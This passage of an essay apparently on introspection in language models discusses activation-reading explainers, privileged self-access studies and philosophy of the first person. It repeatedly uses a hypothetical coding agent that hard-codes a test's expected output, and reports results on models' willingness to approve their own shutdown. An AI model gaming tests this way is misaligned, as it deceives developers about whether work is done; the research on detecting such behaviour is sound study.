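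The two rows for Llama-3.1-70B suggest why a model has trouble explaining another model's activations. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than the target, and its activations have twice as many numbers, so the experimenters had to use a linear map to convert the target's activations. When the map started out random, the large model scored 63.9 on features. When they first trained the map to bring the target's activation for a piece of text close to the large model's own activation for that text, the score rose to 74.1, and the score on whole activations nearly tripled. The two models were still as different as before, so much of the difficulty seems to come from receiving activations in a form the explaining model can't readily use.

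Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that explainer models do better the more their activations resemble the target model's. The correlation has exceptions, but how quickly the models learned is also consistent with it. After training on less than 1 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score at explaining its own features, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score at explaining Llama's.

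Each model also did better than the other on questions about causes when it was the target. On the patching task, Qwen3-8B scored 64.0 per cent on itself, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1 per cent on Qwen. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6 per cent and Qwen 41.7. On the hint task, Qwen scored 83.4 per cent on itself, against Llama's 58.1, and Llama scored 63.8 per cent on itself, against Qwen's 56.7.

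These leads don't seem to depend on reading an activation. In the hint task, the explainer receives only the question and the hint. In the patching task, when Belinda Li and colleagues trained Qwen without the inserted activation, its accuracy fell only to 59.9 per cent, which was still higher than Llama's with the activation. A likely explanation is that a near-copy of the target computes much the same activations when it processes the same text, so it hardly needs to be given them. That would be a form of the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed.

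### Explanations that help an observer

The explainers so far had special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied the explanations that 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, give without it. In one task, a model decides from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measure the explanation's value as the share of possible improvement that it delivers:

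$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If a predictor were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the models scored between 11 and 37 per cent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9 per cent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from another family. Some of this advantage might come from models consulting reasoning they had written before answering. But the Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning,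 also had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

This is good evidence that the explanations carry some information specific to the model. The amount is modest, since another model's explanation of the same answer gave most of the benefit. The other models also had no training on the first model's behaviour, a disadvantage that Binder and colleagues' test removes. Every substitute came from a different family, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation from a model in the same family would have helped as much.

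A model that explains itself better on average can also make serious errors in individual cases. Mayne and colleagues found that about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations from the models they examined led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

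### Controlling for similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed an experiment to separate a model's access to its own states from its similarity to other models. They used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. These nearly identical models make the test stringent. If a model draws on its own states when asked about them, its answers should fit those states better than they fit the states of a nearly identical model.

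The states in question were preferences between sentences. Given a grammatical sentence $S_1$ and a slightly altered, ungrammatical one $S_2$, the experimenters measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated a second score, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, from the probabilities of its possible replies. For every pair of models $A$ and $B$, including each model paired with itself, they computed the correlation between $A$'s replies and $B$'s direct preferences. Their analysis then amounts to fitting an equation of roughly this form:

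$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{similarity}(A, B) + \beta_2 \cdot [A = B]$$

The last bracket is 1 when the two models are the same and 0 otherwise, and similarity is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. If models have privileged access, $\beta_2$ should be positive, meaning that a model's replies fit its own preferences better than similarity alone would predict.

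Song, Mahowald and Hu found that a model's replies correlated more strongly with the probabilities of models similar to it, but that being the same model had no additional effect. Even within one model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never rose above 0.25, although the models answered the grammar questions well. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense sentences, where no choice was correct and the models had more room to differ. The models apparently answered from knowledge of English that similar models share, rather than from the probabilities they would use to produce a sentence.

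Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that Binder and colleagues' result may also be due to similarity. A model always resembles itself more than it resembles any other, and that alone may be why it predicts itself best. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't fine-tune their models, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before training. The missing experiment would train a near-twin on the first model's behaviour and test whether the first model still predicted itself better. Belinda Li and colleagues came close to this when they tested sibling models on describing features, and the original model did no better than its siblings.

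### What an outsider could find out at the same cost

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection more strictly, as a process that gives information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. For example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, and the person correctly says that they have a fever. The definition is meant to exclude this kind of report because, although the person's actual temperature caused it, anyone else could have read the thermometer just as easily.

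Song, Lederman and colleagues were responding to a looser definition from Comşa and Shanahan, on which a model introspects if an internal state causes an accurate report of that state. Comşa and Shanahan's example was a model that inferred its own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens) from a sentence it had just written. When Song, Lederman and colleagues told four models to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. When told to write a factual sentence, they reported a low temperature. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

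The experiment illustrates the definition well but is weak evidence about other internal states. The sampling program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so the temperature may affect the model only through the text.

Under this definition, the agent that runs the colleague's tool on its own activations is not introspecting, however accurate the reading is, because the colleague can run the same tool on the same activations with the same amount of compute. The patient with the thermometer is not introspecting for the same reason.

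### When the advantage disappears

The largest recent test, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), found that models had no advantage in explaining themselves. Its questions were about real behaviour instead of planted hints. To create them, an investigator model looked through responses to ordinary prompts for something unexpected, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function named randomNum, with parameters max and min. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had misled it.

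Experiments like this produce yes-or-no questions with tested answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the response. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained one copy each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 such questions about Qwen, and another copy of each on the same number about Llama. On more than a thousand new questions about each target, the model trained to answer about the other model did as well as the one trained to answer about itself. All four trained models also matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and only read the transcript.

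This is puzzling, because Belinda Li and colleagues found a large advantage with the same pair of models on the hint task, which tests a narrower version of the same question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that such advantages may appear only in some set-ups, or that a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can benefit from any special access. The hint task requires little such learning, but 24,000 examples may not be enough when the questions cover all kinds of behaviour.

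### How much the text already gives away

Text inversion makes it hard to tell whether a reading adds anything to the text that the target processed. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether it does in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that an investigator can get from a target's internal states but not from its input and output, which is slightly different from a model's advantage over other models.

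They returned to a test from earlier work that evaluated readings with questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct served as both target and explainer. Readings from an explainer trained by Pan and colleagues' method contained the right answer 64 per cent of the time, and readings from Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same model also scored 64 per cent when given the original text and the question, with no activation. For Ministral-8B, the text alone gave 68 per cent, compared with 61 for the trained explainer and 27 for Patchscopes. Good scores on this test therefore don't show that a reading conveys anything about the target beyond the text it processed.

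Millicent Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the target, a Llama model, on biographies of invented people that the explainer had never seen. When the facts fitted stereotypes associated with the names, trained readings gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, the figure fell to 3 per cent, and the readings matched the stereotypes more often than they matched what the target had learned. No method got any answers right when the facts themselves were invented, such as countries that don't exist.

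They also reversed the situation, using an explainer that had learned the invented facts and a target that had not. A faithful reading could not have contained those facts, but they appeared in 12 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the method and the type of fact. As with the purple broccoli, the explainer was supplying its own knowledge.

Some failures may be due to the activations rather than the explainer. In a related experiment, a probe trained directly on the activations also recovered the facts less than 40 per cent of the time, so perhaps the activations contained little of what the target had learned. Activation oracles did extract some facts about invented people in a similar test. But the finding complicates the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained explainers. A copy of the target has the same knowledge as the target, so if it supplied its own answer, it would usually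 be right about the target's. It could outperform a different model without extracting any more information from the activation. In the working-days case, a copy of the agent might produce "hard-code the expected output" because that is what it would do itself.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also found that readings added no information when given to an outside observer. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether edits to a prompt would change Gemma-3-27B's behaviour. Its score was the chance of rating a true claim above a false one, with 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.814 from the transcript alone, 0.810 with an activation oracle and 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 3 of 479 cases. A reading of the coding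 agent could likewise mention the test and the number 21 without saying that the agent wrote 21 to pass the test. This is evidence against relying on readings to identify causes that an experimenter can find by editing a prompt, but it doesn't show how well they reveal motives that no such edit could test.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a similar problem for experiments in which models classify their own activations. In one experiment, by Ji-An and colleagues, a program sorts sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce in a model. The model sees some of the results and has to sort new sentences, which it can often do. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' token vectors from before the first layer, and these classifiers matched or beat the model. When they instead used groups that did not follow the sentences'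 meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group. The model had probably been sorting the sentences by meaning.

### An advantage that a copy shares

The similarity between the explaining model and its target accounts for most of these results. Models describe themselves better than unrelated models do on several tasks, but this advantage shrinks or disappears when the comparison includes closely related models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' result fits this account less well, because Qwen and Llama have very different activations but neither had an advantage in explaining itself. Perhaps their questions depended mostly on how language models in general respond to prompts, which either model could learn. Similarity would then help only when the answer depends on details of the target's own computation.

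This kind of advantage comes in degrees. Llama-3-8B has activations very similar to Llama-3.1-8B's and describes that model's features as well as the model itself does, but it is still a different model. Identity doesn't come in degrees, and neither does knowing something about oneself as oneself, which a person expresses with "I". Even if a woman's twin could predict her every decision, the twin would know them as someone else's decisions. Scores that rise smoothly with similarity between models therefore measure something other than a first-person relation, even when the model itself scores highest.

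The colleague in the working-days case already has whatever advantage the agent's weights provide, because the explainer is a copy of the agent's model. Anyone with access to the weights could make another copy. So if the agent has something the colleague lacks, it must be something other than a better explainer.

Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense, because the model must also represent its own states as states. A model uses its activations to judge whether a review is positive, but that alone doesn't show that it is examining them. Similarly, a model could gain privileged access by simulating itself, which would mean running the process in question without representing it. In concept injection, experimenters add a known concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. This guards against answers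 drawn from the text alone, but Singh and colleagues argue that it doesn't settle whether the model represents its states as states.

The negative results are equally limited. In Anscombe's example, an agent opening a window need not be more accurate about it than someone watching from across the room. The agent's knowledge is distinctive because of how it is related to the event, and comparing accuracy scores does not measure that relation.

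## Whether a reading is knowledge of oneself as oneself

Once the agent in the working-days case has the colleague's tool, it writes, "I am hard-coding the expected output." The colleague would write, "It is hard-coding the expected output," from the same reading. Whether the agent's "I" marks a real difference depends on what it takes to know something about oneself as oneself.

### The shopper with the torn sack

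The philosopher John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and Perry eventually realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true, and it was about Perry, but it only kept him looking for the shopper. When he came to believe "I am making a mess", he stopped and straightened the sack in his trolley.

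Hector-Neri Castañeda had earlier found the same gap in the way people report each other's beliefs. In one of his examples, a man who doesn't know he has just become the editor of a magazine reads that its editor has inherited a fortune. He believes that the editor is rich, and he is the editor, but he doesn't believe that he himself is rich. Castañeda wrote this "he himself" as "he*", which stands in for the "I" that the man would use if he knew he was the editor. *First-personal knowledge* is knowledge that a person would express with "I" and that others would report with "he himself" or "she herself".

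Using the word "I" is not enough for a model to have knowledge of itself as itself. Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's statement is evidence about its inner states only if the statement is about the machine that produces it and depends on the state it describes. When Šekrst asked a small chat version of OLMo 2, an open model, to write its own diary, it described a typical human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, the same model produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries. So it could write about an AI's life, but did not do so when asked for its own diary. Larger models with more training may well do better.

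### Being wrong about whose state it is

Some judgements about oneself cannot involve Perry's kind of ignorance. *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (Coliva and Palmira, 2024) describes a woman who sees crossed legs in a mirror and says, "My legs are crossed." If the legs belong to someone else, she has mistaken that person's legs for her own. If she instead judges by how her own body feels, she may still be wrong, because her left calf may only be brushing her right knee. But she can't have felt that someone's legs were crossed and then mistaken that person for herself.

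Wittgenstein illustrated the difference in the *Blue Book* by contrasting "I have a bump on my forehead" with "I have a toothache". Sydney Shoemaker later defined it. A statement "*a* is F" is open to *error through misidentification* if the speaker could know that some particular thing is F and go wrong only by mistaking that thing for *a*. Otherwise, the statement is immune to this error. Immunity is much weaker than infallibility. Someone who says "I have a toothache" may really have sore gums, but can't be wrong about who is in pain.

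The judgement from the mirror is open to the error because the woman needs two premises, that those legs are crossed and that they are hers. A reading in the first person needs two as well:

1. This activation represents a plan to hard-code the output.
2. This activation is mine.
3. So I was about to hard-code the output.

The explainer can supply the first premise, that some model was about to hard-code the output. The second, that the model was the agent itself, depends on whoever copied the activation and chose where to put it. The agent could therefore accept the reading and still sensibly ask, "But was it me?", just as someone can see a person in a mirror without realizing that they are looking at themselves.

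A reading can still give the agent first-personal knowledge. Perry's discovery about the sugar also depended on an identification, and so does most of what people know about their own early lives. Coliva and Palmira give the example of "I was born in 1973", which a person learns from documents and other people. If the agent has good reason to accept the second premise, it could likewise learn that it itself was about to hard-code the output.

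Readings of its own activations couldn't be the source of all a model's first-personal knowledge. Shoemaker pointed out that to accept that something is oneself, one must already be able to think of oneself as oneself. If that ability came from an earlier identification, that identification would have required it too. So a tool for reading activations can add to what a model knows about itself only if the model has some other way of thinking of itself as itself.

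### Swapping the activation

In the original untrained methods, the explainer lacks the second premise. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that Patchscopes and SelfIE "trick" a model into analysing its own states without being aware of it. SelfIE presents the activation as a user's message, so the explainer is like Perry before he realised that the leaking sack was his own.

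A developer could easily get the explainer to write in the first person, so that the tool returns "I was about to hard-code the output." Suppose the colleague then secretly replaces the agent's activation with one saved from a sibling model that was about to hard-code an answer in a separate session. The explainer would still write the same sentence.

If the agent was writing an honest repair, the sentence is false of it, and the only mistake is about whose state the activation was. If the agent was also hard-coding, the sentence is true of it by luck, because the sentence would have been the same whatever the agent was doing.

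The explainer couldn't have avoided the mistake. It draws its reading $z$ from a distribution

$$P(z \mid I, h)$$

where $I$ is the prompt and $h$ is the inserted activation. If two models produce the same $h$, the explainer gives every possible reading the same probability in both cases. In practice a sibling's activations differ slightly, but explainers have coped with such differences. Sibling models described a target's features as well as the target did, and activation oracles extracted secrets from fine-tuned models whose activations they had never processed.

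A developer might use these small differences to train an explainer to reject activations from other models. The explainer would then recognise its own activations by a mark, as a person might pick out her legs in a mirror by her shoes. Errors would be rarer but still possible, and the training wouldn't help if the swapped activation came from another session of the same model.

Shoemaker imagined a similar case for human beings. If surgeons moved part of one person's brain into another person's head, the second might seem to remember, from the inside, things that only the first had done. Shoemaker called this quasi-memory. He concluded that ordinary memory also relies on identifying oneself with the person whose past produced the impressions, although in the actual world this identification is always correct. The philosopher Gareth Evans replied that impressions of someone else's past aren't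 memories, so they can't show what real memories rely on. Even if Evans is right about memory, his reply doesn't apply to readings, because researchers routinely patch activations from one model into another, and the result is still an ordinary reading.

In the swap case, the "I" stays the same when the owner of the state changes. It comes from how the developer trained or prompted the explainer. The developer could have replaced "I" with "the model" throughout the training examples without changing how the explainer is related to the activation. The "I" can express knowledge of oneself as oneself only if its use depends in some way on whose state it is.

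The colleague might try to provide this by adding the line "This vector is yours" to the explainer's prompt. The explainer then has the second premise on the colleague's word, which can be useful. If a shop assistant had told Perry that the leaking sack was in his trolley, he would have learned that he himself was making a mess. But the explainer can't check what it has been told, and the line would have the same effect in the swap case, where it is false. The explainer may also be the wrong one to tell. It has not processed the developer's request and is not about to write any code, so only the agent could stop and put something right, as Perry did with the sack.

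### How models mark what is theirs

Some models track which parts of a conversation are theirs. Yuchen Li, Xintong Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in a message from the assistant (the model's own role), from the user or from the system prompt. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 models could also identify which messages were theirs, and none of the other 12 could. When asked who wrote the message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the model itself, with probability 0.77 for the assistant's version and at most 0.07 for the others.

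The researchers then edited the activations of six models, one of them in two modes, along a few directions that carry the difference. When they gave the assistant's message the values of a user's message, the models almost always denied it was theirs. When they gave a user's message the assistant's values, every model became more likely to claim it, though the size of the effect varied greatly. The models could still report the last number in the message, so the edits had not simply garbled the text.

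Immunity to misidentification rules out only one of these two errors. A model that disowns its own message fails to recognise something as its own, which is compatible with immunity. People with schizophrenia sometimes make this kind of error when they attribute thoughts in their own minds to someone else. A model that claims a user's message makes the mistake that immunity excludes, because it takes someone else's words for its own. For these models, "I wrote that" depends on a mark that can be on the wrong message.

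The mark also indicates a message's role in the conversation. Yuchen Li and colleagues wrote the test messages themselves, so the models were recognising what the conversation presented as theirs rather than what they had produced. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without written reasoning, removing an empty block that the chat format adds to the assistant's messages reduced the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. An activation from the coding agent's own message might carry such a mark into the explainer's run, but so could one from the sibling's message, because the sibling was also writing as an assistant. The mark could help an explainer tell the agent's states from the user's, but it wouldn't settle which assistant a state belonged to.

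### What "I" could refer to

So far we have assumed it is clear which activations are the agent's own. But thousands of instances of a model can run on the same weights at the same time, so "I" could refer to several things. The table lists three possible writers of "I was about to hard-code the output" and shows whether each would be the same self as the agent that wrote the code.

| If "I" refers to | Unmodified copy used as explainer | Fine-tuned copy used as explainer | The agent, later in its session |
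|---|---|---|---|
| the weights | same | different | same |
| the run, meaning one process working on one task | different | different | same |
| the conversation | different | different | same |
| the character the model plays | perhaps the same | perhaps the same | same |

Only the agent itself qualifies in every row. A fine-tuned explainer has different weights from the agent, though Belinda Li and colleagues think explaining a model as it stands is more useful than insisting on self-explanation in the strictest sense.

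The weights are a poor candidate for what "I" refers to when an agent reports its actions. Suppose two copies of the agent receive the same task, and one hard-codes the answer while the other repairs the function. If "I" referred to the weights, "I am hard-coding the output" and "I am repairing the function" would both be true, and the developer could not use either statement to work out which copy to stop. The run is a better candidate because it writes the code.

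The conversation may not pick out a single model. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model could receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it had taken part from the start. The second model would then write "I" about code the first had written. The character raises another difficulty, because a model computes states for everyone in a transcript. An activation that represents a plan to cheat might represent the user's plan, or a plan the model expects some other coder to have. Lindsey lists as an open question how far models bind particular states to the assistant character.

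Training can change what a model treats as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues explaining what "I" refers to. They repeated this for five answers: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Before training, the models almost never said that an identical deployment elsewhere was themselves. Afterwards, those trained to identify with their weights said so 70 per cent of the time, and those trained to identify with a single running process never did.

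Their choices in described scenarios also changed. Models trained to identify with their weights approved their own shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18 per cent of the time if an unrelated model would. For the untrained models, the figures were 47 and 58 per cent. The word "I" was therefore connected to what the models chose, somewhat as it was for Perry. But Hao and Ho could attach it to any of five things. If a developer trained the agent to count every run on its weights as itself, it might accept a reading from another run as its own, but this would not help it know what it was doing in the current run.

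### Whether there is anyone to know

Comșa and Shanahan call their definition of introspection "lightweight". It requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report of that state, so it leaves most of these questions aside. They exclude cases in which a model merely imitates human reports. For example, when asked how it had written a poem about elephants, Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. But they count Gemini's inference about its own sampling temperature as introspection.

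On this definition, an accurate reading of the agent's activation would count as introspective if the agent passed it on as a report about itself. It would not count in the swap case, because no causal process links the agent's state to the report. But the two cases differ only in where the activation came from, and the agent could be thinking of itself in the same way in both.

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that the definition leaves out the one who introspects. Her first objection is that language models have no subject that persists through the process. She compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which can be rich and consistent even though no one has the thoughts in it. Following Jonathan Birch, she adds that each step of a conversation is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, and only a written record connects them. On Derek Parfit's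 account of persons, what matters is the right kind of causal connection between earlier and later psychological states, and she doubts that a chat history can provide it.

Comșa and Shanahan anticipate part of this worry. They ask for the sentence and the report in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity, and they note that human memory is also fallible and easily influenced. Another reply is that a transformer's attention draws directly on activations from earlier in the session while the agent writes its message, so the agent's later states depend on its earlier ones as well as on the words. Zakharova could correctly answer that any copy of the model would recompute the same activations from the same text, but this shows only that the connection is easy to reproduce. Her objection applies more strongly to self-interpretation than to an unaided report, because self-interpretation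 adds a second run that has no access to the rest of the session.

Zakharova's second objection is that models' self-reports are open to error through misidentification. Gemini judged its temperature from a piece of text, and it could have judged another model's temperature from that model's text in the same way. She compares this to a person who rereads a paragraph and works out from its style whether the writer was anxious, which works the same way whether or not the reader wrote it. She suggests testing whether models judge their own temperature better than that of other models. Song, Lederman and colleagues ran such a test and found no advantage.

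This seems right about temperature, and it extends to readings. Any explainer can work from an activation once someone has copied it, although activations are not public in the way text is. Within a single run, however, attention can reach only that run's activations, so a model that reported on its states by this route would not need to work out whose they were. Copying an activation out of the run raises that question. Zakharova's objection concerns reports that models base on text, so it doesn't rule out reports made through attention.

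Some evidence suggests that unaided reports can have the right pattern. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used concept injection and found that models could often tell that something unusual had happened but couldn't name the injected concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Like the person with sore gums, they were wrong about what the state was but still registered that something had happened in their own processing. This fits immunity to misidentification but doesn't establish it, because the experiment included no one else's state that the models could have confused with their own.

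The third objection is that the lightweight approach counts far too much as introspection. A heating system with a thermostat in every room monitors its own states, reports them to the owner's phone and uses them to control what it does, but nobody thinks it introspects. Zakharova directs this objection mainly at François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who define introspection as representing one's current mental states in a way that can guide behaviour. They would reply that a thermostat has no mental states. She answers that if it had them, the monitoring could work in exactly the same way.

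This is partly a dispute about the word "introspection." Comșa and Shanahan say that their concept of it is minimal, and that it fits theories on which people understand themselves much as they understand others. But even Kammerer and Frankish say that a scientist who learns about her own mental states by applying a theory to images of her brain is not introspecting. An agent that runs a tool on its own activations is doing something very similar.

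### Anscombe on the word "I"

Both sides of this debate assume that "I" refers to something, and they disagree about whether a language model has the right sort of thing for it to refer to. In "The First Person" (1975), Anscombe argues that "I" doesn't refer at all. If it did, there would have to be a way of thinking of its object that guaranteed that the speaker was thinking of herself and knew it. The body can't be that object, because someone who had lost all sensation could still think "I". Only a Cartesian ego, a thinking substance present in every thought, would meet the requirement. Anscombe denies that there is such an ego, so she concludes that "I" doesn't refer. On her view, "I" works more like the "it" in "it's raining", which doesn't refer to anything.

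To show how "I" differs from a name, she imagines a society in which everyone has two names. One, from "B" to "Z", is on the person's chest and back, where others can see it. The other is stamped on the inside of the wrist, and it is "A" for everyone. People use "A" to report their own actions, which they learn about by observation. If B says "A is pumping water", the others check the report by finding out whether B is pumping water. A statement using "A", like one using "I", is therefore true if it is true of the speaker, but these people seem to lack self-consciousness.

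Wiseman's *What am I and What am I doing?* (2017) is about the connection with *Intention*. For Wiseman, the real difference between "I" and "A" is that only people who use "I" can say what they are doing without observation. A woman who says "I am replenishing the water supply" is doing what her words describe, and she says so without having picked out a person and found that the person is replenishing it. Anyone can then look and see whether it is true of her. Wiseman concludes that the people in the "A" society have no concept of intention. They have no unmediated control of their bodies, so they could act only by giving orders to others, who are in the same position.

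Most philosophers reject the claim that "I" doesn't refer. Coliva and Palmira call the claim highly revisionary and would accept it only as a last resort. Evans objected that people who say "I am happy" and "John is happy" are saying the same thing about different people, which is hard to explain if the first statement isn't about anyone. Shoemaker held that "I" refers to the speaker without the speaker having to identify anyone. Wiseman's conclusion about intention is also open to dispute. Sarah Paul thinks people infer what they are doing from what they intend, so lacking non-observational knowledge of their actions would not by itself stop them from acting intentionally.

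The contrast between "A" and "I" holds despite these objections, because it concerns how people come to make the statements. It also fits the swap case. When the explainer writes "I was about to hard-code the output", its "I" works like "A". We check the sentence by finding out what the model did, and the explainer arrived at it by examining something it was given. An agent that learned what it was doing only from such readings would also be using "A", even if it wrote "I". An agent that already knew what it was doing could use a reading as a dancer uses a mirror, to check a movement she already knows is hers.

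## Whether a reading is a kind of observation

Suppose the agent in the working-days case has good reason to believe that the activation is its own. It still learned about the activation from a tool, which suggests the following argument:

1. Practical knowledge does not derive from the thing known.
2. A reading derives from an activation that exists before it.
3. When a reading and its activation disagree, the reading is wrong.
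4. None of this changes when the explainer and the target are the same model.

So a reading is observational knowledge, and an agent that relies on one knows what it is doing only as the colleague does.

The first two premises apply Anscombe's distinction between practical and speculative knowledge. The third uses her test for telling them apart, and by that test a reading is like the detective's list, not the shopper's. The fourth is that a model is not exempt just because it is reading itself.

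The argument is missing a step, because a reading describes an activation, while "I am hard-coding the expected output" describes an action. To infer the action from the activation, the agent has to assume that the activation is having its usual effect. This makes the agent's knowledge of the action more indirect, but no less observational.

### A test by intervention

Philosophers disagree about what it means for knowledge to derive from something. But experimenters can change a model's activations and its text, so we can restate the contrast as a prediction about the effects of those changes. We constructed the test below by combining activation patching with Schwenkler's question about what a shopper would do if he noticed that he had picked up margarine.

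Let $S$ be the state that a reading describes, $R$ the reading, $A$ the action, and $U$ the agent's own understanding of what it is doing. The notation $do(X = x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside and lets everything else run as usual. If the reading is an observation, then

$$P(R \mid do(S = s)) \neq P(R \mid do(S = s')), \qquad P(A \mid do(R = r)) = P(A \mid do(R = r'))$$

Changing the state changes the reading, but changing the reading leaves the action as it was. If the agent's understanding is practical, then

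$$P(A \mid do(U = u)) \neq P(A \mid do(U = u'))$$

Changing the understanding changes the action.

In the working-days case, the experimenters first replace the activation just before "21" with one from a run in which the agent writes a general solution. The agent now writes code that counts days, and the colleague's tool returns something like "write a general solution". Next, they restore the original activation and edit the reading in the colleague's file to say "write a general solution". The agent still writes the line that returns 21. Finally, they change what the agent takes itself to be doing from making the test pass to making the function count correctly. The agent stops hard-coding the answer if that understanding was guiding it.

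| What the experimenters change | The colleague's reading | The agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| the activation before "21" | changes | changes |
| the reading in the colleague's file | changes | stays the same |
| the agent's understanding of what it is doing | changes, if the tool is accurate | changes |

In the top row, the reading and the code change together because both depend on the activation. An experimenter who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the reading influenced the code.

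The direction of the change matters too. Suppose a man who wants butter is holding butter but comes to believe that it is margarine. He puts it back, because the belief makes him correct what he takes to be a mistake. If we had changed his understanding of what he was there to buy, he would have gone looking for margarine. An agent acts to fit its practical understanding, whereas a false observation often makes it correct something that was not wrong. If an agent meant to hard-code the answer and received the false reading "write a general solution", it might treat the reading as an observation and go back to make sure that the line still returned 21.

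Research on introspection in language models mostly tests whether a model can observe its own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria from Lindsey. A model's report of its state must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report inside the model, so the model can't just infer its state from something odd it has already written. And the report must draw on an internal representation of the state, rather than translate the state directly into words. A report could meet all four criteria without affecting anything the model did next.

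Some self-reports fail even the observational half. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), experimenters asked three open models how they would answer a question if someone pushed their activations towards a particular emotion, such as joy. Some prompts included example answers that belonged to a different emotion, such as anger. The experimenters then compared the words of each report $R$ with the answers the model really gave under the named emotion, $Y_\tau$, and under the wrong one, $Y_\sigma$:

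$$\Delta_\sigma = S(R, Y_\sigma) - S(R, Y_\tau)$$

Here $S$ measures how many content words two texts share, so a positive score means the report was closer to the wrong emotion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from −0.012 without examples to +0.114 with four misleading ones. The other two models also moved towards the wrong emotion, but by less. The shifts are small, and the models were predicting what they would say in a hypothetical situation, not describing a present state. But the experiment illustrates a general problem. A report that follows the prompt can be just as accurate as one that follows the state, and experimenters can tell which it follows only by changing either the prompt or the state while holding the other fixed.

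### Editing a reading to change what a model does

Results from natural language autoencoders seem to contradict the prediction that changing a reading does not change the action. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a reading to say that even numbers were penalised, Opus 4.6 began to give odd numbers.

But the edited words affected the model only through a vector added to its activation, which is an intervention on its state. Editing the text alone would have left Opus 4.6 still giving even numbers.

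*VERS* (2026), a method for steering models that reason in writing, makes the separation especially clear. Its developers have a verbalizer describe activations from one piece of a model's reasoning, and then they edit the descriptions. A reconstructor turns the original and edited texts into vectors, from which the developers build a single fixed direction. Later, while the model works on a problem, a program adds that direction to its activations at paragraph boundaries. Neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor runs at this stage, so the model has no reading to guide it. *VERS* also compares this direction with one built without descriptions.

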